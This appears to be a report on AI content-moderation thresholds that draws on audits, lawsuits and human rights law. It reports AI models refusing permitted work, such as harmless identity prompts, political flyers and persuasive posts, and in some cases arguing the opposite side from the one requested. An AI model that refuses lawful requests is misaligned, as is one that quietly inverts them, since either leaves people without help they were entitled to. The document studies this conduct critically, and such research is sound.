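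Later work has found a similar pattern in models' refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas report that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos in one benchmark. The older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message saying only that the writer loved their people and was proud to be Jewish. How well models handled hostile prompts also varied by group. Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model in the test.

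Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves in a friendly or defiant way, are even harder to moderate. A 2025 audit found that five moderation services over-block them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that members of the same community disagree about such words and that automated moderation does not capture these differences. A better classifier cannot fully solve the problem, because the company must still decide whose view its policy should follow.

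Filters also change after an audit ends, and a single audit of identity-related speech cannot detect those later changes. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) therefore repeats its tests over time.

### Television, comedy and counselling

*Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails* (Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's moderation service on fiction, using scripts from popular American television shows and scripts that GPT had written for the same shows. The service flagged nearly 70% of the real scripts and nearly 20% of the generated ones.

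Many of these flags were probably correct under OpenAI's policy, which makes no exception for threats in fiction, so the audit is better evidence about the policy than about the classifier's accuracy. Still, a screenwriting app that blocked every flagged text would have been useless for most of these shows.

Comedians described similar problems in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), an interview study of performers who had tried writing with language models. One asked for dark humour, but the model did not write it, apparently because it treated the request as a sign of suicidal thoughts. Another argued that writers can moderate themselves because they won't use a bad joke. These accounts do not show how often such problems occur, and the performers could not always tell a filter's block from a model's refusal.

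Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since applied the television study's method to counselling, in *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations*. They ran 258 transcripts of conversations between counsellors and clients through OpenAI's current moderation model, Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Earlier researchers had rated the counselling as high quality in 154 transcripts and low quality in 104.

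OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the material and ShieldGemma flagged 1%, so these two rarely interfered with ordinary counselling. Llama Guard flagged 28%, and about nine in ten of its flags came from its "Specialized Advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice. Giving advice is part of a counsellor's job, so these flags are mostly policy errors. A developer could correct them by switching off that category, whereas loosening the threshold for every category would also let through more content about suicide or abuse.

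The same systems missed most of the counselling responses that the researchers considered harmful or inappropriate.

| System | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 8.6% | 52.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 2.9% | 51.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 34.3% | 50.9% |
| Mistral model trained for this task | 51.4% | 58.2% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful responses that the system flags and the share of acceptable ones that it leaves alone. Random guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard's score implies that it flagged about 33% of acceptable responses and almost the same share of harmful ones, so its flags were nearly useless for telling the two apart.

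These results are uncertain. Several of the recall figures are exact fractions of 35, which suggests the test may have included as few as 35 harmful responses. Llama Guard's overall flag rate of 28% is also lower than the rates implied for both harmful and acceptable responses, so these figures probably come from different sets of items. General filters are designed to detect threats or sexual content, not bad counselling. A counsellor who calmly dismisses a client's distress may do harm without breaking any rule in OpenAI's policy.

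Evidence on legal work and research into violence is more indirect. Microsoft lets administrators switch off Copilot's content protection for legal review, investigations and social work, which suggests that its filters were interfering with this work. But this does not show how many lawyers or investigators had trouble, or how often.

### Grok and the sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Some of the people were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that simple prompts were enough to get such images and that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that number from a sample. It counted sexualised images of people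 who appeared to be children, so some of the images may not have met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

A filter could have stopped such a picture by checking the request and the uploaded photograph, the model could have refused, or another filter could have checked the finished image before X published it. Hash matching would not have helped, because the images were new. The users made plain requests, so evasion does not explain why the other safeguards failed.

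The available evidence points to missing rules and safeguards more than to a poorly chosen threshold. Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. She also cites a lawsuit accusing xAI, Grok's developer, of failing to use standard industry guardrails, an allegation that a court would have to test.

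Even a working filter might have missed many of the images if its policy covered only explicitness. A filter that grades sexual content by severity could rate a picture of a woman in a bikini as safe or low because it is not very explicit. The picture is harmful because Grok made it from a photograph of a real person who had not agreed to it. A filter cannot detect this from the finished image alone. It also has to check the uploaded photograph and the request, and the policy has to forbid that combination of photograph and request.

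The DSA requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as low risk. A company that leaves a product out of its risk assessment has no estimate of the harm from content its filters miss, and so no sound basis for choosing a threshold.

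X at first emphasised punishing users. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes a company statement that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. Suspending an account may deter others, but it comes too late for the person in the picture. In mid-January, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This changed both X's policy and its technical controls, but the announcement doesn't show how many requests the new block misses.

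Regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, opened an investigation in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating under the DSA and had not reached a decision by early December, according to Vergnolle. Most of what the public knows about the failed safeguards therefore comes from journalists, campaigners and lawsuits.

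### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging in *Raine v. OpenAI* that the company's systems detected the danger and let the conversations continue.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The number of flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, since ChatGPT already blocked some requests for copyrighted material.

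OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, it attributed the harm to misuse of ChatGPT and pointed out that its terms barred people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT's replies to him had included advice to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

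If the complaint's figures are right, the classifier worked for many of the messages and the main failure came afterwards. A stricter threshold would have produced more than 377 flags, and a looser one requiring 90% confidence would have left 23. Neither threshold would have stopped the conversations unless a flag triggered some action. A court would also have to establish whether the system produced these scores during the conversations and whether anyone at OpenAI could see them.

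The classifier may have failed as well. The complaint alleges that the classifier gave a photograph he uploaded on the day he died a self-harm score of 0%, despite everything he had written before. A classifier that examines one image or message at a time can miss a danger that is obvious from the whole conversation. In a blog post published on the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The company also wrote that content sometimes got through because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds.

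In an amended complaint in October 2025, the parents also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on self-harm before their son's death and had instructed the model to keep talking to users who raised the subject. Such a rule can be reasonable, because abruptly ending a conversation may leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. But if the conversation continues, the service needs another way to respond to repeated warnings, such as switching to a more careful model, referring the user to a crisis line or alerting a parent.

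OpenAI has since changed what happens after it detects distress. In September 2025, it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering, and it introduced parental controls that can alert parents when a teenager may be in serious danger. These measures still depend on the classifier detecting the warning signs. A false alarm can also cause new harm, for instance by revealing a teenager's private conversation to an abusive parent, so alerting a parent may require a higher threshold than showing a crisis line.

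## Which fundamental rights a threshold affects

Before the cost rule can set a threshold for alerting parents to a suicidal teenager's messages, someone must decide how much weight to give the teenager's life and privacy. Human rights law limits the acceptable reasons for restricting speech and sets conditions on how to restrict it, but it doesn't specify those weights.

### The rights on each side

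The table lists the main rights at stake, with their articles in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became legally binding in 2009. Most of these rights also appear in two older treaties. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is a UN treaty with more than 170 member states, and the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) binds 46 European countries.

| Cause | Right (Charter article) | Example |
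|---|---|---|
| Over-blocking | Expression and information (11) | A resident gets no help with a leaflet criticising the mayor |
| Over-blocking | Arts and sciences (13) | The novelist loses the stabbing scene, or a virologist loses an answer |
| Over-blocking | Non-discrimination (21) | A filter blocks a harmless message because it mentions the writer's religion |
| Under-blocking | Human dignity (1) | A chatbot writes propaganda that calls an ethnic group vermin |
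| Under-blocking | Life (2) | A chatbot gives a user instructions for suicide |
| Under-blocking | Private life (7) | A chatbot undresses a real person in a photograph |
| Under-blocking | Rights of the child (24) | A chatbot makes a sexual image of a child |
| Scanning | Private life and personal data (7 and 8) | An employee reads a flagged prompt about the user's illness |

Blocking a question about how much paracetamol is dangerous can protect the life of a user who is planning an overdose, but it can endanger a life if the user is trying to save a friend who has taken one. A filter that blocks too little can also restrict expression, because abuse drives some of its targets out of public debate.

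The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from sexual exploitation, but it also gives them a right to seek and receive information. A homework app with a very low severity threshold might keep violent pornography from a 15-year-old and also block the same child's question about contraception.

Scanning affects privacy even if the filter makes no mistakes. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and the filter has to process every message to find the few harmful ones. The intrusion is slight if the check is automatic and leaves no record, but more serious if the provider stores flagged prompts, lets employees read them or reports the user.

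If employees read everything the filter flags, the threshold determines how many people lose some privacy. In the earlier example of a million prompts, employees would read almost 15,000 more harmless prompts under the strict setting than under the loose one.

### The test for restricting speech

Freedom of expression is not absolute. The ICCPR, the ECHR and the Charter all allow governments to restrict it if they meet similar conditions.

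| Condition | ICCPR, Article 19 | ECHR, Article 10 | EU Charter, Article 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear rule | Provided by law | Prescribed by law | Provided for by law |
| A legitimate aim | Rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals | A longer list, including crime prevention and confidential information | The EU's general-interest objectives, or the rights and freedoms of others |
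| Necessity and proportionality | Necessary for the aim | Necessary in a democratic society | Necessary and proportionate, and leaves the essence of the right intact |

The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the ICCPR, reads a proportionality requirement into the word "necessary" in Article 19. A restriction must be the least intrusive way to achieve its aim, and the aim must be important enough to justify the loss of expression.

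Experts from the Council of Europe, which drew up the ECHR, have considered how Article 10 applies to generative AI. Their *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that badly designed filters can at worst amount to censorship, and that inadequate moderation can help hate speech spread. The experts consider harm to freedom of expression especially likely when moderation is automatic, lacks human oversight and ignores context such as satire or art.

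The note has little legal force. A steering committee on media adopted it in December 2025. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting of the Ministers’ Deputies on 8 April 2026* (2026), the Ministers' Deputies, who represent the member governments, took note of it at that meeting but did not adopt it. They did adopt a formal recommendation on online safety, which carries more political weight but does not bind governments either.

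### A blocked history lesson

Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot to explain to a class of 15-year-olds how the Nazis murdered six million Jews, and the filter blocks the question as violent. A court could apply the test directly if a law required the block. If the company chose to block the question, the test would still be a useful standard for judging its decision.

The company first needs a rule that people can find and that is precise enough for them to predict what it forbids. Microsoft's definitions list history as a safe context but also put references to the Holocaust at medium severity, so they would not help the teacher much. Many teachers would not find the definitions at all, because a stock apology does not identify the rule the filter applied. The block probably fails the test at this first step.

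The company also needs a legitimate aim. Protecting Jewish people from hatred would qualify as protecting the rights of others, and sparing children from gruesome detail might qualify too. Avoiding bad publicity would not, because none of the three texts lists that as a legitimate aim.

Blocking the question must then help achieve the aim. Refusing to explain the Holocaust does nothing to protect Jewish people, and could harm them if the pupils learn about it from deniers instead. Refusing might spare the pupils some gruesome detail, but the teacher can decide what to show the class. The company also has less restrictive options, such as answering without graphic detail, using a more lenient violence threshold for teachers' accounts, or training the classifier to distinguish history from Holocaust denial.

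Finally, the benefit of the block must justify the loss. The loss is modest because the teacher can open a textbook, but the block is still disproportionate because its benefit is close to zero. Article 52 also protects the essence of the right. One blocked question leaves that essence intact, but a filter that stopped every discussion of the Holocaust would be much harder to defend.

The result could be different if a user asked for a leaflet claiming that the Holocaust never happened. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held that a Holocaust denier could not rely on Article 10, because his aims contradicted the Convention's basic values. The UN committee is less categorical. In 1996 it accepted a French conviction for denial, but in 2011 it stated that the ICCPR does not permit general bans on mistaken opinions about past events. On either view, the filter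 has to distinguish the teacher's request from the denier's, although the two may use mostly the same words.

A threshold must also be proportionate overall. Every filter makes mistakes, so one wrongful block does not make the whole system disproportionate. In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (2022), a case about checking uploads for copyright infringement, the EU's Court of Justice held that a filter would violate freedom of expression if it could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content. The court did not set an acceptable error rate. If the same reasoning applied to chatbots, 20 wrongful blocks for each additional correct one would be hard to justify for mild insults but might be acceptable for instructions for suicide.

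The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), in the version sent to the Ministers' Deputies, recommends assessing a safeguard before introducing it, to avoid restricting expression too much. For a filter, this could mean applying the new threshold to past conversations and checking a sample of what it would have blocked.

### Companies' rules under the same test

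The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, applied the ICCPR test to the published hate speech rules of eight AI companies. xAI had none. Of the other seven, only Mistral gave a complete list of the characteristics its policy protects, but its terms of service contained a similar list ending in "etc." None of the seven stated which legitimate aim its rules served.

Google was the only company to mention possible exceptions for education, science and art. An exception might help the history teacher, but the researchers considered the clause too vague to count because Google did not explain how it decides when to grant an exception.

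The researchers were more generous about necessity. They credited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for publishing evidence of their efforts to reduce unnecessary refusals or give more constructive answers. This evidence shows that the companies were aware of the problem, but not that they had compared several ways of preventing harm and chosen the least restrictive.

### Severity in human rights law

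A product's severity level describes a piece of content. Human rights law also grades severity, but the grade depends heavily on facts outside that content.

Article 20 of the ICCPR requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The Rabat Plan of Action, which experts adopted at a UN meeting in Morocco in 2012, sets out six factors for deciding whether such speech is serious enough to be a crime.

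| Rabat factor | What a court would consider | What a chatbot's filter usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Social and political tensions at the time | Perhaps the earlier conversation |
| Speaker | The person's position and influence | An account, often anonymous |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite hatred | Whatever the user's messages reveal |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are | The text itself |
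| Extent | How public the speech is and how many people it reaches | Nothing about what the user will do with the answer |
| Likelihood | The chance that harm will follow, and how soon | Very little |

A user might ask for a speech urging villagers to drive out a minority by force. Under Microsoft's definitions, a call for violence against a group is high severity. Nobody has heard the speech when the user requests it, but under the Rabat Plan it could be criminal if a politician later gave it to an angry crowd, though not if an actor gave it in a play.

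The Rabat threshold would be far too high for a content filter, because it is meant for criminal punishment. Under the Rabat Plan of Action, less serious speech may justify civil penalties, and some lawful speech still raises concerns about tolerance and respect. A company can reasonably decline to write a racist speech for a user who has committed no crime. But the difference between the filter's threshold and the Rabat threshold matters when a flag leads to a suspension or a report to the police, because a "high" grade is not evidence that the user has broken the law.

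Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, severity depends on the effect on people. There are three criteria: scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far it can be put right). The ratings in this table are illustrative.

| Mistake | Scale | Scope | Remediability |
|---|---|---|---|
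| Blocking the teacher's question | Low | Potentially every school that uses the service | High, because the company can fix the setting |
| Blocking a suicidal person's request for help | Potentially fatal | Few people | None if the person dies |
| Giving instructions for suicide | Potentially fatal | Few people | None if the person dies |
| Making a sexual image of a real person | High | One victim or thousands | Low once the image has spread |

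Microsoft would grade the teacher's question the same whether the filter blocked one teacher or a million. Under the Guiding Principles, blocking a million teachers is more severe because its scope is greater.

The three criteria can also improve the cost rule: scale and remediability help to estimate the harm each mistake does, and scope corresponds to the number of mistakes. For example, a wrongful block does less harm if the company offers a quick and effective appeal, so the company can justify a somewhat stricter threshold. Companies that cannot deal with every problem at once should start with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make irreparable. This supports giving priority to suicide instructions and sexual images, though companies should still fix the problem with the history lesson eventually.

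### Whether the duties bind private companies

Human rights treaties bind states. The think tank's earlier study, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), acknowledges that the ICCPR's standards do not apply directly to private companies, but uses them as a benchmark because they are global and relatively robust. The Guiding Principles do apply to companies, though no court enforces the principles themselves. Under them, companies are responsible for looking for ways to honour human rights when local law conflicts with those rights.

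Article 14(4) of the DSA places an enforceable duty on online intermediaries to be diligent, objective and proportionate in applying and enforcing their restrictions, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. This duty covers the choice of threshold, because choosing one is part of applying a rule. That holds even if, as a company could argue, the duty leaves it free to write whatever rules it likes. A threshold that blocked history lessons could therefore breach the duty even if the ban on glorifying violence that it enforced was acceptable.

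Article 14 covers restrictions on information that users provide. A prompt fits that description, but an answer written by the model may not. On a narrow reading, the duty would apply when a filter checks the teacher's question but not the chatbot's reply, although blocking either has the same effect on the teacher.

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act apply only to the largest online platforms and search engines. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including how their moderation systems affect those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and negative effects on dignity, privacy, expression, non-discrimination and children's rights. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, paying particular attention to how those measures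 affect fundamental rights.

If OpenAI makes the filter on ChatGPT's search function stricter to meet its new duties in January 2027, it must therefore also consider what lawful content the stricter setting would block. Neither article specifies an error rate, so the company will have considerable room for judgement until regulators or courts narrow it.

In the United States, the First Amendment restrains only the government, so users cannot invoke it against a private company that blocks their prompts. It may instead protect the company. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited social networks' power to remove posts. The Supreme Court reasoned that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be a form of expression, and that a state may not interfere merely to create a better balance of views. An AI company could argue that its filter settings are similar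 editorial choices. The comparison is imperfect because a social network presents selected posts to an audience, while a chatbot's filter often blocks a private request that nobody else will see.

In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nevertheless sought comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons (Calvert, 2026, *Chilling Political Dissent*). The Future of Free Speech told the FTC that the policy would itself violate the First Amendment, according to a notice that appears with Calvet-Bademunt's *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*.

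Government pressure on companies makes it harder to distinguish private choice from state censorship. If a law orders a company to block a subject, the state is responsible and must satisfy the full test. If the law only threatens fines for harmful content, the company chooses the threshold but has a strong reason to block lawful speech as a precaution.

### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

The Council of Europe's experts say it is unsettled whether a model's output is protected speech, and the European Court of Human Rights had not ruled on a generative AI case when they wrote their guidance. The answer may affect whether blocking the output raises a free speech problem. The experts suggest considering how much control a person had, how and why the company designed the system, what the output conveys, and how closely it reflects what the person wanted to express.

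By these criteria, the novelist has a fairly strong claim, because a person who plans the characters, requests a particular scene and revises the result is using the model to express something. Someone who sets up an agent to post thousands of comments without reading them has a weaker claim.

A severity threshold may affect users' freedom to receive information even if, as sceptics can argue, a model has no opinions of its own and so no interest in free speech. Article 19 of the ICCPR also protects the freedom to seek and receive information, and Article 10 of the ECHR protects the freedom to receive it. A government that blocked a weather database would restrict people's access to information even though a database has no right to speak.

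*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned the death of a teenager who had used the company's chatbot. In May 2025, a US federal judge was not prepared to hold, at that early stage of the case, that the chatbot's output was speech, but allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

In *Leander v. Sweden* (1987), the European Court of Human Rights explained that the right to receive information basically stops governments from withholding what others are willing to share. A user therefore has a good argument if a state forces a chatbot to block an answer that the company is willing to give. The right adds little when the company itself does not want to give the answer, and the user then has to rely on laws such as the DSA.

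### Chatbots and political criticism

Political speech receives especially strong protection under human rights law, so it is a useful test of whether chatbots restrict too much. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of ten models from six companies. The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. A trust set up by Meta funds its work, but Meta had no role in the research.

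The researchers chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In March 2026 they sent each model seven kinds of request about four leaders or institutions in each place, repeating every request five times. They wrote in English, connected from Australia and collected 13,524 responses.

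Two of the seven requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive jurisdictions and 34% for the restrictive ones. The gap was large for some models and absent for others.

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
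| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the Board's text. One of its tables contradicts them, apparently because the rows for several Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT models are swapped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping and fulfilled all five for one criticising Donald Trump. When it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering every political figure "regardless of country", a rule it had not followed for Trump. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. The Board cautions that models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable.

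Refusals like these would be hard to justify under the test for restricting speech. Thai law does not govern a protest in Brisbane, so it cannot supply the clear rule that the test requires. The UN Human Rights Committee also considers laws that punish criticism of the authorities incompatible with the ICCPR. Protecting the user from arrest is a better reason, but a warning would usually do that with less harm to expression. A flyer's author may also live in Australia and face little danger.

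The study's researchers switched off the filters that Google and Microsoft provide with the models, so the 14% and 34% are rates of refusal by the models and do not show how content filters treat political speech. A chatbot with its filters on might block more. The results also do not show why the models refused. The Oversight Board suggests the cause could be bias in the training data, later training to make the models safer, deliberate restrictions, or a mixture.

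The Inquirer's *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech* mentions a separate study by researchers at American universities, which found that US-built models are vulnerable to foreign controls if their non-English training data reflects government influence. Such influence may have contributed to the Board's results, but neither study establishes that it did.

The Oversight Board found no significant gap in refusals between permissive and restrictive jurisdictions when it asked for opinions (41% for both) or for content involving violence (94% for permissive jurisdictions and 92% for restrictive ones). For critical material, it calculated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group, after adjusting for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets. This estimate is imprecise because it covers only ten jurisdictions, and its confidence interval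 runs from 2.75 to 27.1.

Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Restrictive laws in Taiwan cannot explain this. Some models may avoid subjects they associate with political conflict, and such subjects are common in countries that punish dissent.

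### Requests for controversial arguments

The Future of Free Speech tested a wider range of political subjects in August and September 2025. It sent each of eight models 64 prompts on questions such as whether transgender athletes should compete in women's tournaments and whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory. All the requests were for lawful content, 24 for the arguments behind a position and 40 for a Facebook post promoting one.

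| Model | Arguments accepted | Posts accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% |

Most models explained an unpopular view more readily than they helped to promote it. Free expression includes trying to persuade others. A company might defend the difference by pointing out that a post can spread, but people can also spread posts they write themselves.

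Acceptance rates had risen since a smaller test in February 2024, from 36% to 73% for Anthropic, from 46% to 91% for Google and from 71% to 80% for OpenAI. The newer test used more prompts, so the improvement may not be exactly that large. The researchers chose the subjects themselves, wrote only in English and sent each prompt once. They also did not distinguish blocks by filters from refusals by models. The eight companies' models may behave differently now.

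Grok's perfect score shows that a test of this kind can reveal little about a service's overall effect on rights. Within months, users were getting the same company's chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. The prompts in the study were all lawful, so accepting them could only raise a model's score. A fair comparison would also need requests that a service ought to block.

Counting refusals can miss cases where a model restricts expression by arguing the opposite of what the user requested. Greene and Shapiro, in *Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools*, turned 50 news headlines into 264 questions and collected 1,056 responses from each of four models. None of the models refused a request, but when asked for a social media post arguing "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V3 argued "yes" 22% of the time.

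Some of those apparent reversals may be errors by the model that classified the posts, which matched human judgements in 89% of the cases checked. Such errors probably don't explain the whole result, because the same model classified only about 3% of Gemini's "no" posts as arguing the wrong side. A user who asks for one argument and receives its opposite gets no help expressing the requested view, even without a block or an ordinary refusal.

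Greene and Shapiro also found that OpenAI's moderation service had flagged the headlines behind 21 of the questions for harassment. The models answered those questions anyway, but a developer who used the flags to block requests would have blocked questions drawn from ordinary news coverage, 16 of them on LGBT subjects.

### Whether rival services cure the harm

A company accused of over-blocking can point out that other chatbots are available. The two larger studies partly support this. Grok accepted every controversial prompt, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast wrote flyers about Xi Jinping that other models would not. The history teacher also has search engines, libraries and textbooks.

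European human rights law gives this argument some weight. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a private shopping centre had refused to let campaigners collect signatures there. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, partly because the campaigners could campaign elsewhere. But it left open a different result if a ban on entering private property prevented any effective exercise of freedom of expression or destroyed the essence of that right.

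Changing chatbots can be difficult. A pupil may have access only to the service the school has bought. The Council of Europe's guidance note describes how people become locked in when they cannot easily take their past conversations to another service. It recommends letting users download their data and obtain an explanation of how the system works, and suggests publicly funded alternatives. If users do not know that a filter has blocked or changed an answer, they have no reason to look elsewhere.

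AI products that seem to be alternatives to each other may run on the same model. The Oversight Board notes that one company's model can underlie a bank's customer service tool, a coding assistant and a writing app, so a restriction built into the model can affect them all. A cloud provider's default filter threshold can likewise affect many products if their developers keep it.

Competition helps the victims of under-blocking even less. When someone uses a chatbot to turn a woman's photograph into a sexual image, she may never have used that chatbot herself, so she cannot protect herself by switching to another. If one company tightens its filter, a person who wants such an image can look for a competitor with a weaker filter.

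## What providers disclose about their filters

Article 15 of the DSA requires online intermediaries, except small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. Intermediaries that use automated tools must describe the tools, their purposes and their safeguards, and give "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Under Article 42, the largest platforms and search engines must report every six months.

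The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. That part of Article 42 names only platforms, not search engines, so Microsoft and OpenAI don't have to publish how well the filters in Bing and ChatGPT's search function work in each language.

Companies' early reports differed so much in format that researchers struggled to compare them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced two standard templates, one for numbers and one for descriptions. Companies have had to use these templates since 1 July 2025. They must publish the completed files within two months of the end of each reporting period and keep them public for at least five years.

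Researchers disagree about whether these reports have to include useful error rates. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy distinguishes operational metrics, such as the number of blocks and appeals, from evaluation metrics, such as precision and recall. A computer can count blocks, but a person has to judge whether each block was right. Davy argues that the DSA asks almost entirely for operational metrics, and that the accuracy indicators companies have published are essentially meaningless.

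*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that the new templates require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall. All eight social networks in the study gave overall figures for all three, which supports this reading.

### The first standard reports

The eight networks' reports cover the second half of 2025. The table shows some of the figures they gave for their automated moderation.

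| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

YouTube's figures, taken literally, mean that its automated tools caught 15 of every 10,000 items that broke its rules and were almost 99% accurate. Both figures can be true if only about 1.1% of the items broke the rules. YouTube may also have calculated the first figure, recall, in an unusual way. Facebook's tools missed almost half the violations, but their accuracy still rounds to 100%.

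The templates standardise the names of the measures, but each company judges its own mistakes. X's recall is nearly twice Facebook's, but this doesn't show that X's filter is better, because the companies have different rules and may have tested different kinds of content. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown.

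### Bing's reports

Microsoft has published reports on Bing under the DSA since October 2023. Bing's classifiers check search queries and the prompts that people send to its AI features. In the report for January to June 2026, Microsoft states that it tracks precision, recall, error rate, and "under blocking and over blocking" for these checks, partly to avoid unduly limiting access to information.

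The written report doesn't give values for any of these measures, and neither do the written reports for the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, which contain almost the same sentence. Since July 2025, such figures have belonged in the template for numbers, but the rules don't prevent Microsoft from including them in the written report too.

Even the values would not reveal over-blocking that results from the policy itself, because Microsoft's reviewers judge Bing's decisions against Bing's own policies.

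Microsoft gives no error rate for its checks on uploaded images. Its *Bing Transparency Report* for the first half of 2025 has a section on automated detection under Article 15(1)(e), which requires error rates, but the section covers only hash matching. Microsoft writes that it tracks how often it reverses a decision, for instance after an appeal, but doesn't give the rate. The 2026 report has no separate section for this provision.

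The European Commission can demand information that companies don't publish. In May 2024 it ordered Microsoft to hand over internal documents and data that an earlier request had not produced. These concerned the risks of Bing's generative AI features, including false answers and deepfakes. The Commission gave Microsoft until 27 May and warned of fines of up to 1% of annual turnover. Microsoft's reply went to the Commission, so the public learned little about the filters from it.

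### Whether checking a prompt is "content moderation"

In a footnote, Microsoft argues that Bing's search and AI features do not generally carry out "content moderation" as the DSA defines it, because users don't provide the content and Bing doesn't host it. It says that prompts, like search queries, only trigger systems that keep the service working as intended, and that those systems produce the answers. Microsoft says it describes the classifiers anyway.

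If this argument is right, Article 15 does not require companies to disclose error rates for the prompt classifiers, because it covers automated tools only when companies use them for content moderation.

Article 3 of the DSA defines content moderation as an intermediary's efforts, automated or not, to detect, identify and address illegal content or information that breaks its terms. The material has to come from "recipients of the service", which includes people who use a service to look for information. The definition covers removing material, making it harder to find and suspending the accounts of those who provide it. It doesn't require the intermediary to host the material.

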